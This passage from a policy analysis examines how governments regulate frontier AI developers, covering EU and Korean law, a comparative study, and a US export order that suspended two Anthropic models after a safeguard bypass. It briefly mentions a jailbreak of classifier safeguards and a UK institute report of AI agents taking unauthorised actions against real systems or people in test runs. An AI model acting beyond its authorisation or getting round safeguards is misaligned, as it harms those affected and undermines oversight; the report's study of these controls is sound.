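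Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, counts about 35 people working on enforcement at the EU's AI Office and wants them to concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models. Pour Demain, a think tank, recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Touzet's advice is easier to follow, and it matches the risk better than spreading inspectors evenly over every company whose models are trained with more than 10^25 operations. However, it would leave the other companies largely to supervise themselves.

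The Office can hire outside experts, and has contracted METR, an American group that evaluates frontier models, to help with methods for assessing loss of control. This is one of five contracts, each on a different kind of systemic risk. Evaluators who work with developers voluntarily complain that access is inconsistent and that they get days instead of weeks. Experts the Office appoints under the Act would have a legal right to the access they need. However, Christoph warns that very few independent evaluators are qualified to assess frontier models.

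Staff shortages limit some of these powers more than others. A handful of lawyers can send every signatory a request for documents, but the Office needs specialists to read the answers and notice what is missing. A withdrawal order would need even more preparation, because the developer could challenge it in court and would have far more engineers to support its case. Staff shortages alone may therefore lead the Office to request documents often, which is its weakest power, and rarely order a withdrawal, which is its strongest, regardless of how the US government would react.

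### South Korea's law

South Korea is the only other jurisdiction in Schwab and colleagues' sample with binding, economy-wide duties on companies that build general-purpose models. Its AI Framework Act, also called the AI Basic Act, took effect on 22 January 2026, along with a decree that fills in the details. The law covers conduct abroad that affects Korea's market or users. The Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea's New AI Framework Act* suggests that it may reach further than the EU's law, since a company might not need to put anything on sale in Korea to be covered.

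The Act's main safety duty falls on companies whose AI systems were trained with a very large amount of compute. They must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and submit the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. Under the decree, the duty applies only if training used at least 10^26 operations, the system uses state-of-the-art technology, and its risks could broadly affect people's lives, safety or fundamental rights.

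The ministry may not know which models qualify. While the decree was still a draft, Asia Business Daily reported that no Korean or foreign model met the 10^26 standard. But Epoch AI estimates that Grok-3 had already passed that figure in February 2025. The ministry may have used different estimates, or none at all. A regulator that doesn't know which models qualify needs companies to tell it, and the Korean law gives them little reason to.

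Foreign companies without an office in Korea may have to appoint a domestic representative, who submits safety results and deals with the ministry. The International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act* lists three thresholds, any one of which is enough: total revenue of 1 trillion won ($662 million) in the previous year, AI revenue of 10 billion won ($6.6 million), or an average of a million daily users in Korea over the last three months of the year. The requirement therefore covers start-ups with many users but few sales. The representative gives the ministry a useful contact, but appointing one doesn't bring the developer's engineers or servers within the ministry's reach.

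The ministry can inspect premises, compel companies to submit data and order them to stop a violation. The maximum fine for ignoring such an order is 30 million won (about $20,000), which is negligible for a frontier developer. It equals 0.3% of the 10 billion won in AI revenue at which a foreign company needs a representative. The ministry is also holding back most investigations and fines for at least the first year, except in cases of serious harm such as a death.

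A large American company might well obey a Korean order anyway, because it has employees and business customers in Seoul, and few companies want a public dispute with the ministry that regulates their industry. The pressure to comply would then come from the company's other interests in Korea rather than from the penalty in the Act.

### A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations

The two laws treat a model that falls between their thresholds very differently. An American developer might, for example, train a chatbot model with 5 × 10^25 operations and offer it in both places.

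| | EU AI Act | South Korea's Framework Act |
|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | 10^25; the model has five times as much | 10^26; the model has half as much |
| Role of the threshold | Creates a presumption the developer can rebut | One of three conditions, all of them required |
| Duty to assess and reduce serious risks | Yes, unless the rebuttal succeeds | No |
| Other duties | Documentation, copyright policy, summary of training data | Telling users that they are dealing with AI, labelling output, a representative if the company is large enough |
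| Maximum fine | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | 30 million won (about $20,000) |

In the EU, the developer has to notify the Commission, test the model and report serious incidents, or persuade the Commission that the model is an exception. In Korea, the model does not meet the compute condition, so the duty does not apply, regardless of the other two conditions. Korean officials could not use it to demand the developer's safety results, even if the model turned out to be good at designing pathogens.

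California's SB 53 also applies only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, so the Commission would have more legal authority over the safety testing of this American model than the state where its developer is based.

Suppose the developer then trains the same model further, with another 6 × 10^25 operations. The total of 1.1 × 10^26 passes Korea's compute threshold, because the law counts cumulative training. But if the leading developers have moved beyond 10^27 by then, the company could argue that its model is no longer state of the art and escape the duty again. Korea's extra conditions keep the law focused on the leaders as technology improves. They also give every borderline company grounds to dispute whether the duty applies, whereas under the EU's rule the developer has to argue against duties that already apply.

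A developer that complies with the stricter law may already meet most of the laxer one's requirements, as the theory of the Brussels effect predicts. It would have a European risk assessment ready to translate if Korea asked for one, but the assessment helps Korean officials only if the company chooses to share it.

### Twenty jurisdictions compared

Schwab and colleagues tested how unusual the EU and Korea are. Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, five researchers searched for rules on general-purpose AI in official sources from the EU, the United Kingdom, France, Germany, Switzerland, Canada, Brazil, Chile, Peru, Israel, the United Arab Emirates, Kenya, Nigeria, South Africa, India, Singapore, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and Australia. They looked for four things: assessment of large-scale risks, model evaluation, prohibitions and the means to detect breaches, and reporting of serious incidents.

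The researchers recorded each relevant section of a law, guideline, strategy or bill separately, noting whom it addressed and its legal force. An AI model, Claude Opus, helped with about 80% of the records, and a researcher checked every one against the original text. They also recorded when a completed search found nothing, after an outside expert had reviewed the findings for that jurisdiction. In total, they recorded 382 provisions and 205 confirmed absences. Recording absences matters because readers of an ordinary list of AI laws can't tell whether a missing country has no rule or was never examined.

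Eighty-five of the 382 provisions (22%) are binding and in force. The EU has 26 of these and Brazil has 18. Ten jurisdictions, including Japan, have none of their own, although two of them, France and Germany, are bound by EU law. South Africa has no provisions of any kind because its government withdrew a draft AI policy in April 2026.

Few of the binding rules concern the companies that build models. Brazil's binding rules apply mainly to its courts' own use of AI and to people who spread synthetic campaign material. Only six of the sample's 136 provisions on evaluation are binding, and most of the 136 let the company or agency assess itself. Outside the EU, no developer has a binding duty to report serious incidents. Bills in Brazil, Chile, Kenya and Nigeria would create stricter duties for developers, but none has passed, and two Chilean experts expected their country's bill to go no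 further in its present form.

Schwab and colleagues state in their summary that no jurisdiction outside the EU "imposes a binding evaluation duty on a model developer". But in their detailed findings, they count Article 30 of Korea's Framework Act as such a duty. The English contents list of the Act from the Korea Legislation Research Institute (2026) gives that article's title as "Support for verification and certification of AI safety and trustworthiness", which suggests help for companies that want certification. ECIPE, a Brussels think tank, likewise reads the Act to mean that providers of high-impact AI should "endeavour" to get certified. The summary is therefore probably right about evaluation duties.

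Article 32 of Korea's Act, on safety, is binding and requires developers above the threshold to assess and reduce risks. Schwab and colleagues classify it as risk assessment, separate from evaluation. That can give the wrong impression of Korea's law, because the two overlap in practice. A developer could hardly assess whether its model helps with cyberattacks without testing it. But the EU's Act expressly requires adversarial tests, while Korea's leaves the method to the ministry's notices and guidelines.

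Schwab and colleagues identified 144 public bodies with some role in governing AI. Nearly half have enforcement powers, including Korea's science ministry, an older institution that took on AI later. But of the 31 bodies that governments created specifically for AI, only four have such powers: the EU's AI Office, two Emirati bodies, and a commissioner proposed in a Kenyan bill. The new institutes have the technical staff to test models but generally can't order anyone to change them.

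Each section of a law counts as one record, so a long statute scores higher than a short one that has the same effect, and a sweeping ban counts no more than a minor reporting rule. The four categories draw heavily on EU law, which makes EU law look more complete than it might under different categories. Schwab and colleagues chose the twenty jurisdictions for their variety, so 22% is not an estimate for the world.

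The study also leaves out defence and national security rules. Governments often keep these secret, so failing to find one is weak evidence that none exists. Yet they may be among a middle power's strongest legal tools, if they let ministers seize equipment or ban a supplier on security grounds. Norway's power to restrict a data centre in the national interest is a public example.

Legal texts don't show what officials and companies do. A binding rule may go unenforced for years. A Japanese expert told the researchers that companies understand guidance from a ministry to mean "obey", although it has no legal force.

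### Regulating through banks, platforms and public buyers

Most governments put duties on a developer's customers because they already regulate those customers. A central bank, for example, already licenses and inspects banks and can punish them. To impose the same duty on a developer in San Francisco, it would usually need a new law and some way of enforcing it abroad. About a quarter of the documents in the study regulate a single sector, such as finance, health or elections.

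This works best in finance. The study found five documents on AI from financial authorities. None is a statute, but 15 of their 21 provisions come from bodies that can enforce them. The Central Bank of the UAE, for example, tells the institutions it licenses to have qualified outsiders review the cybersecurity of their AI suppliers every year. An institution that ignored this guidance would risk its licence. Israel's anti-money-laundering authority tells institutions to report suspicions that arise from deepfakes or other generative AI through an existing reporting system.

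A developer that sells to an Emirati bank has to cooperate with the security review or lose the contract, but it can commission one review and give the same report to every bank in the world. The rule gives the central bank evidence about the developer's security and perhaps leads to some repairs. Like Brazil's rule, it gives the regulator no say over training.

The other weakness is that a bank supervisor's reporting rules cover only financial dangers. Banks would have nothing to report if, for example, a laboratory worker made a pathogen with the help of a model that banks also use. Korea's financial guidelines go unusually far by asking firms to immediately report any AI incident that might become systemic, even before any harm has occurred, but they are voluntary and also apply only to finance.

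The law can also reach platforms. India's 2026 rules require online intermediaries to report certain illegal AI-generated material to the authorities, and intermediaries that don't act can lose their legal protection for what users post. These rules can get a harmful image removed quickly, but they don't stop the model from producing another. They therefore suit harms that spread through a few large platforms and can still be undone once someone notices them.

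A government can also set conditions as a customer. Japan's 2026 guideline on buying and using generative AI requires suppliers to complete check sheets on conformity and testing. Officials verify the system before its release and again after a major update to the model. The second check is useful because a developer can change the model behind a service overnight, and a test of the old version may no longer apply. In Australia, New South Wales requires its agencies to ask whether an AI system can be shut down without resisting and whether it shows signs of deception.

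These questions are about the model itself, which most rules on use don't cover. A supplier that won't answer them loses the sale, and the government needs no treaty or extraterritorial law. The value of the contract limits the government's leverage. If a developer would have to retrain its model to satisfy one ministry, it will probably give up that ministry's business. It would have more reason to comply if many governments made the same demand, or if its private customers started to copy the government's check sheet.

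Purchasing rules are also easy to defend politically, because a government that asks foreign and domestic suppliers for the same evidence is only being a careful buyer. Schwab and colleagues found no purchasing rule in their sample that favoured domestic AI companies.

### Britain's expert institute

The United Kingdom has taken almost the opposite approach to the EU, with much technical expertise but no legal power over developers. Its AI Security Institute tests frontier models for dangerous capabilities, tries to break their safeguards, and measures how much they help someone attempting a harmful task. But the institute has no statutory mandate. Companies choose which models to submit, and it can't make them change a model because of what it finds.

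The tests produce information that the public would not otherwise have, even from developers' paperwork. In July 2026 the institute reported nineteen events, across ten test runs, in which AI agents took unauthorised action against real systems or people. If the institute found the same behaviour in a model due for release the next day, it could warn the developer and advise ministers, but the developer would decide whether to delay the release.

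By cooperating, developers get skilled testers and a good relationship with a government, and the arrangement is less burdensome than a law would be. But avoiding a law is a reason to cooperate only while a law remains possible. The government has not introduced an AI bill, and the longer it goes without one, the less a company has to fear from withholding its next model or allowing only a few days for tests.

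Schwab and colleagues found 44 relevant provisions in the UK, 12 of them binding. All 12 come from the Online Safety Act 2023 and the Crime and Policing Act 2026, and none puts a duty on the provider of a general-purpose model. British officials can therefore use these provisions against a website that carries illegal AI-generated images, but not against the company that trained the model.

If Britain's institute found a serious danger and its agreement with the developer allowed it to share the result, it could alert the EU's AI Office, which can demand documents, run its own evaluation and order changes. Canada and Japan, whose institutes also lack enforcement powers, could do the same. Any order would apply only to the EU market, so people in Britain would benefit only if the developer chose to make the change for everyone.

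## Orders that host governments have given to AI developers

No US statute on frontier AI lets officials withdraw a model, but in June 2026 the Commerce Department used export control law to do so. Its order to Anthropic took two leading models offline worldwide within hours. US officials have also pressured developers through requests, purchasing decisions and investigations. Chinese officials have intervened in a company sale, researchers' travel and the choice of chips.

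### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both run on the same underlying model, which the company considers better at finding and exploiting software weaknesses than all but the most skilled people. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of partners, for defending computer systems. Fable 5 was for everyone else, and its safeguards included classifiers, smaller AI systems that block what look like requests for help with a cyberattack.

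The government then learned that researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and rents it computing power, had found a way around some of Fable's safeguards. According to David Sacks, officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or pull the model, and the company refused (Rozenshtein 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove 2026) cites a Politico report that Dario Amodei had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily.

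On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary. According to Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026), the letter required the company to get a licence before exporting or transferring two of its models to any country or to any "foreign person" anywhere, and threatened criminal and civil penalties if it disobeyed. The order took effect immediately and covered Anthropic's own foreign employees.

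Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone that evening. Americans lost access too, though the order did not forbid Anthropic from serving them. The company's older models stayed available.

Two weeks later, on 26 June, Lutnick partly eased the order, but Fable stayed offline. A second letter lifted the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's own foreign staff, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The list included more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, and Lutnick kept the right to change it at any time.

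The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The classifier also blocks harmless requests from programmers more often.

Anthropic also promised to give officials earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, and to lend them staff during the tests. It said it would quickly tell them about serious bypasses of those safeguards and patterns of misuse, set up teams and reserve computing power for joint research, and help write a voluntary security standard for the industry. A court could not easily enforce these promises because they were made in a blog post, but Commerce could send Anthropic another letter.

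This is close to ideal evidence of direct leverage. According to the government, Anthropic refused a request, the government imposed a restriction backed by penalties, and Anthropic then changed its safeguards and release plans. However, the known technical change was to a filter on top of the model, and nothing public suggests that officials made Anthropic retrain the model.

### Two accounts of the security flaw

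Officials feared that a hostile user could get past Fable's safeguards and use the cyber abilities they block. Sacks claimed that the technique could help make a cyber weapon work, and accused Anthropic of putting a consumer product ahead of safety.

Anthropic disputed this on the day of the order, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company called the bypass narrow and said the software weaknesses it revealed were minor and already known. Government, private and in-house testers had spent thousands of hours on Fable's safeguards without finding a "universal" jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. Anthropic later reported that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same weaknesses.

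Most of the public technical detail comes from Anthropic, which had an incentive to play down the flaw, but its account has some support from the government. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), told a House committee that the order was based on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model (S&P Global, 2026). Asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, Kessler pointed to another part of the department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

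Officials may still have had reason to worry, because a small gap in a very capable model's safeguards can matter more than a large gap in a weak model's. But if Kimi K2.7 could do the same work, withdrawing Fable did very little to hinder attackers.

### How export law reached a chatbot

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the Commerce Department the power to require export licences, and BIS usually sets the requirements in public rules. It can also require a single company to get a licence for particular exports by sending it an "is informed" letter. The letter is confidential and takes effect immediately, without the public notice and comment that normally come before a rule. According to Kessler, BIS doesn't need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments to send one, although they review ordinary licence applications.

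BIS has regularly used such letters to stop American firms from sending chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* says that the tool is familiar but that the breadth of this order is unprecedented, because it covered every foreigner in the world.

Lutnick relied on two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). They were a section of the Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a regulation on exports that might end up with military intelligence agencies in listed countries, such as China and Russia. The regulation could justify a licence requirement for a Chinese military contractor much more easily than one for a civilian in Norway.

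Four members of the House, two from each party, questioned the first ground as well. In their *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), they asked whether the department had gone through the interagency review and public notice that the Act requires before officials identify an emerging technology.

Export law can also apply to transfers within the United States. Under the deemed-export rule, a company that releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the country has exported it to that person's home country. The rule covers releases to engineers on work visas, but not to citizens or permanent residents.

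Export control law fits model weights fairly well, because sending them abroad is much like sending a blueprint. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to the law firm King & Spalding. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule.

Remote use fits much less well, because a person who types a question into Fable gets an answer and never receives the weights. BIS said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that a company does not export software by letting foreigners use it over the internet, as long as it transfers no technology or source code. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, BIS also explained in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not in itself a "release" of it.

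Commerce could reply that access gives away the technology itself, because a foreign company can "distil" a model by asking it huge numbers of questions and training its own model on the answers. According to Harvard Law Review, this argument is doubtful because the deemed-export rule leaves out the machine-readable version of ordinary software, even though skilled people can sometimes work backwards from it to the source code. Commerce could also reply, as Rozenshtein suggests, that some of the model's answers might be controlled technology, for example if they explain how to build software for cyberattacks. That argument could support a ban on certain answers, but Lutnick's letter named the models, not particular outputs.

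An order covering only the weights would have been easier to defend but almost useless against the danger officials described. The weights never left Anthropic's servers, so ordinary users could have kept using Fable. Rozenshtein observes that the order would instead have shut out Anthropic's own foreign staff, possibly including some of the people needed to repair the flaw.

The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS the power that it appeared to assume in June. It would let BIS require licences when a foreign person uses a controlled item over a network from another location, if the secretary decides that this could seriously endanger national security or foreign policy. The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries’ Remote Access* (2026), but the Senate has not passed it.

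| Situation | Export law as BIS has usually read it | If the Remote Access Security Act passed |
|---|---|---|
| A developer copies the weights to a server in Norway | An export, if the weights are controlled | No change |
| A Canadian engineer on a work visa handles the weights in San Francisco | Probably a deemed export, if the weights are controlled | Little change |
| A Canadian visitor in San Francisco sends the model questions | Probably not an export | BIS could require a licence |
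| A customer in Toronto sends the model questions | Not an export | BIS could require a licence |

The last two rows assume that a model counts as a controlled item, which the bill does not settle. Its supporters in the House mostly talked about Chinese companies renting American chips, and one, Representative Michael Baumgartner, described the bill as covering people from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. But the text printed in the Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026) covers any foreign person, so a future secretary could use it to issue another worldwide order. The secretary would have to inform two congressional committees of any planned regulations but would not need their approval.

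On 16 November 2026, without waiting for the Senate, the US Commerce Department issued a rule on remote access to advanced American chips and servers. The rule requires overseas data centres that serve companies from China, Russia and some other countries to identify their end users, according to *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026). It concerns hardware, but it suggests that the department thinks its existing powers cover some kinds of remote use.

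No judge has ruled on the June order. On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, an American customer of Anthropic with employees in Canada, sued to overturn it. Legion dropped the case once Anthropic restored access, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. Officials can therefore threaten to use the same power again without a court having confirmed that they have it.

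### OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had its next model, GPT-5.6, ready while Fable was still offline. The White House offices for cybersecurity and for science and technology policy asked the company to offer the model first to a small set of government-approved partners. This was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026).

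On 26 June OpenAI gave about 20 companies access to the model. CAISI tested the model, and OpenAI sent engineers to Washington to answer questions. General release followed on 9 July.

Accounts differ on whether OpenAI had a choice. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, OpenAI described the limited preview as a response to a request and added that such a process should not become the long-term default. The company said it had "shared" the partners' participation with the government. But Quartz (2026) reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff in a memo that officials were approving access customer by customer.

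Axios' *Scoop* (2026) described the episode as ending when the administration lifted restrictions and gave OpenAI approval. A White House official denied this, saying that companies decide when to release their models and need no permission. The official cited President Trump's June executive order, which rules out mandatory licensing.

No public document ordered OpenAI to wait, and the company could legally have refused. But OpenAI had just seen Commerce take a competitor's best models off the market. According to the government, that competitor had refused a request. Kessler told Congress in July that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary process.

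A government's request is direct leverage when a company grants it to avoid a probable order rather than out of goodwill. OpenAI's case looks more like an attempt to avoid an order, although nobody outside the company can be sure what it would have done if Fable had still been on sale. OpenAI also had its own reasons for caution, because it described GPT-5.6 Sol as its most capable model for cybersecurity. It could well have staggered the launch anyway, as Anthropic did in April when it gave an earlier Mythos model only to selected partners.

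### The Pentagon's "supply chain risk" designation

Months before the export order, the Pentagon tried and failed to use its position as a customer to change Anthropic's terms. Anthropic had signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025 but did not allow it to use Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, told officials to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026) reports that Hegseth gave Amodei three days to accept the language on 24 February and that Anthropic refused on 26 February.

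President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models. On 3 March Hegseth formally designated Claude a supply chain risk, which barred defence contractors from using it in their work for the Pentagon. Three days later the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Claude as soon as practical and within 180 days.

Anthropic challenged the department in two courts because officials had relied on two separate legal designations. In August a federal judge in California ruled that one was "unlawful retaliation", according to *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026). On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other, which was made under a 2018 law on the security of government purchases. The majority held that the department had "ample support" for its view that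 having Claude in its systems was a national security risk.

Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) explains that the two rulings do not contradict each other because they concern different laws. The appeals court left the Pentagon free to keep Claude out of its own systems and out of the work contractors do for it, but did not give the department authority over Anthropic's other customers. Anthropic was considering a further appeal.

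The threat didn't work in February because Anthropic could afford to lose the contract. The contract was worth $200 million, less than two days of the company's spending on compute and infrastructure between July and September 2026. Losing contractors as customers may have cost more, and a smaller developer that depended on defence work might have given in. The government was trying to remove Anthropic's limits on how its models could be used, so direct leverage can weaken a developer's safety rules as well as strengthen them.

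### The FTC inquiry and the San Francisco lawsuit

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has started by demanding information. In mid-October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations, in an inquiry that began that summer. It reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (October 2026). Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives and said people at other AI companies had received similar demands, Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (October 2026).

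The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive practices in any industry, so it does not need an AI law. If a developer advertised a safeguard that it knew did not work, for example, the FTC could treat the advertisement as deceptive. It often settles such cases with an order that lasts 20 years and exposes the company to fines for later violations. These orders can also cover models. In a 2021 settlement, the FTC required Everalbum, a photo app company, to delete facial recognition algorithms it had developed with users' photos.

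Anthropic has acknowledged that the inquiry could force it to change how it designs its models. But a subpoena only compels a company to answer, and contested cases can take years. The power behind the inquiry also depends on what the company has told its customers or done to them, so it is poorly suited to regulating a developer that describes a dangerous model honestly or uses one only internally.

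On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, asking the court to go much further than governments have and stop further development of the most advanced models. The nonprofits rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and quote company leaders' warnings about the dangers of AI, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (November 2026).

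The groups' first obstacle is that private plaintiffs under California's Unfair Competition Law must have lost money or property because of the practice. A warning about a future catastrophe doesn't meet that requirement, which wouldn't apply to the attorney general. The companies can also argue that SB 53 was written on the assumption that frontier development will continue, since it sets rules for how developers report the risks. The suit will probably not halt training, but if it isn't dismissed early, the plaintiffs could demand internal safety documents.

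An order to stop developing models would cover more of a model's life cycle than Lutnick's letter did. It would apply to training and the company's internal use, which an export order cannot stop if only Americans are involved.

### Interventions by the Chinese government

Chinese officials have used their authority over people, deals and hardware. The Manus case involves people and deals. Chinese entrepreneurs founded Manus, a start-up known for an AI agent, and moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025. Meta announced in December that it would buy the company for a reported $2 billion or more. In January 2026, China's Commerce Ministry said it would examine whether the deal complied with Chinese rules on export control, technology transfer and overseas investment.

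In March the Financial Times reported that officials had barred two of Manus's founders from leaving China. In April the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, prohibited the purchase and told the companies to undo it.

Manus built its agent on other companies' models, so it was not a frontier developer. Even after it moved its headquarters to Singapore, the Chinese government still had power over it while its founders were in China. A frontier developer such as DeepSeek, whose engineers and offices are in China, would find it far harder to leave.

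The government also restricted or discouraged travel before any deal was at stake. In early 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States. The officials feared that travellers might reveal confidential information or that American authorities might detain them. Such limits keep expertise in the country and show researchers that the government has power over them, but they don't change any particular model.

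Instructions about chips affect model development more directly. In September 2025, according to the Financial Times, the Cyberspace Administration of China told large technology companies to stop testing and ordering a chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. In November Reuters reported that new data centres with state funding had to use only Chinese AI chips, and that those at an early stage of construction had to remove foreign ones.

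DeepSeek's experience suggests that officials can get a company to try something its engineers can't yet make work. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that the authorities had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei's chips. After repeated technical failures, DeepSeek went back to Nvidia's chips for training and used Huawei's only for running the model. The release slipped by months.

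Most of this comes from journalists' unnamed sources, and "encouraged" may mean anything from a polite suggestion to an order. None of the reports describes officials stopping the release of a model because it was dangerous. The officials wanted to keep technology and talent in China and reduce dependence on American suppliers. A government that can choose a developer's chips and keep its founders in the country could very likely make it delay a release too, but these cases don't show that the Chinese government has wanted to.

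### Speed, reach and arbitrary use

The Fable order worked faster than any procedure in the state laws or the EU's AI Act. The AI Office would normally request documents or talk to the company before restricting a model, whereas Lutnick only had to send one letter to one company. Such speed would be valuable if someone were using a model to attack hospitals that night.

The order also left little room to correct a mistake. According to Anthropic, the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Officials described their evidence only verbally, although the company had reviewed a report that it believed was the basis of the order. The order set no public criteria for Anthropic to get its models back. The members of Congress who wrote to Lutnick asked what the criteria would be and who would apply them.

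The order affected users in every country, though most of their governments had no say in it. A hospital in Kenya that relied on Fable would have lost access at the same moment as a bank in New York. The second letter went further by letting Commerce choose which organisations got Mythos back, and the first ones it chose were American.

But the order's legal basis was foreign access, so Anthropic's American employees could have kept using the models or training their successors. Losing foreign colleagues would have slowed that work, perhaps badly, because AI companies recruit from all over the world.

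Several facts suggest that officials may have singled Anthropic out. The company was already in court against the Pentagon, and Hegseth publicly celebrated the export order. Anthropic said competitors' models could reproduce the worrying result, but the government reportedly had no plans to restrict those models. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes Dean Ball, who had briefly worked for the Trump administration, as saying he could not tell whether the motive was hostility to Anthropic or extreme caution about security.

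Two weeks later, officials also restricted OpenAI, with which they had no such quarrel. This is some evidence that they were acting out of caution. They treated OpenAI more gently, but it had cooperated before launch, while Anthropic was already selling its model and, by the government's account, had refused to act. Critics of Anthropic also point out that the company itself had advertised the dangers of Mythos, and say it should have expected a government to believe it.

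The procedure may matter more than the motive. Just Security notes that unless the administration is willing to consider wider rules on AI safety, one-off private directives may be Commerce's only option. Honest and vindictive officials would then send the same kind of letter, and outsiders would struggle to tell them apart. Anthropic itself wants the government to be able to block unsafe models, but through a statutory process with clear technical standards. That process would be slower, although a law could allow a short emergency suspension and require officials to give their evidence within a few days.

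### What developers can do back

American developers can sue, but a lawsuit is often too slow to help. The California ruling in Anthropic's favour came almost six months after the Pentagon's designation. Fable was offline for less than three weeks, barely enough time for a court to read the arguments. Anthropic complied with the export order at once and left a customer to challenge it, which was sensible because disobeying could have brought criminal charges. A company can also have non-legal reasons to settle. Anthropic was preparing to list its shares, and Bove notes that open hostility from the administration could have hindered the listing.

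Developers have more influence over the rules that come later. Anthropic reports that it worked closely with several federal bodies for ten weeks while they developed the approach behind the June executive order. After the suspension, Anthropic began working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google to draft a common way to judge jailbreaks. The draft has four criteria: how much a jailbreak lets an attacker do beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes, and how easily someone could discover it.

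If Anthropic's account of the Amazon finding is right, the finding would score low on the first criterion, because weaker models could do the same. Officials who adopted this scale would find it harder to justify a similar order. Adopting it may be good policy, and companies do know more than officials about how jailbreaks work, but officials would then be using a test written by the companies they regulate.

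Congress gives developers another way to seek relief from an order. The House letter of 18 June asked Commerce to reply by 26 June, the day Lutnick eased the order. The timing may be a coincidence, because Anthropic was negotiating with officials throughout. But the department had some reason to take the letter seriously, because one of the four signatories was Jay Obernolte, the Republican who helped write the draft federal law on AI.

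The government's reliance on these models is probably the strongest restraint. The Pentagon allowed up to 180 days to remove a product it had declared a security risk, presumably because staff could not replace it immediately. When Commerce first eased the June order, it restored the version with fewer safeguards because organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure needed it. Rozenshtein adds that a long ban could have damaged confidence in the whole American AI industry, which gave officials a reason to settle quickly.

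The federal government's reliance on AI models protects the industry better than it protects any one company. While Fable was offline, federal agencies could still use models from OpenAI and Google. If the Commerce Department had withdrawn every leading American model at once, the government would have lost much of its cyber defence.

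## What happened when other governments acted against foreign AI services

The governments of Italy, Brazil, Malaysia and several other countries without a frontier developer have tried to make foreign AI and internet companies change what they do. Most got companies to change the service their own residents use. Very few affected how a company trained a model, and some companies with no staff or property in the country made no changes.

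### Italy's order against ChatGPT

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI on 30 March 2023 to stop processing the data of people in Italy. Ten days earlier, a data breach had let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations. The Garante believed the company had no adequate legal basis for training on personal data, told users too little about this practice and did not check their ages.

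The Garante relied on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which covers companies anywhere that offer services to people in the EU and allows fines of up to 4% of worldwide turnover. OpenAI had no establishment in the EU at the time, as the trade news site PPC Land points out, so the Garante did not have to wait for another country's regulator to take the lead.

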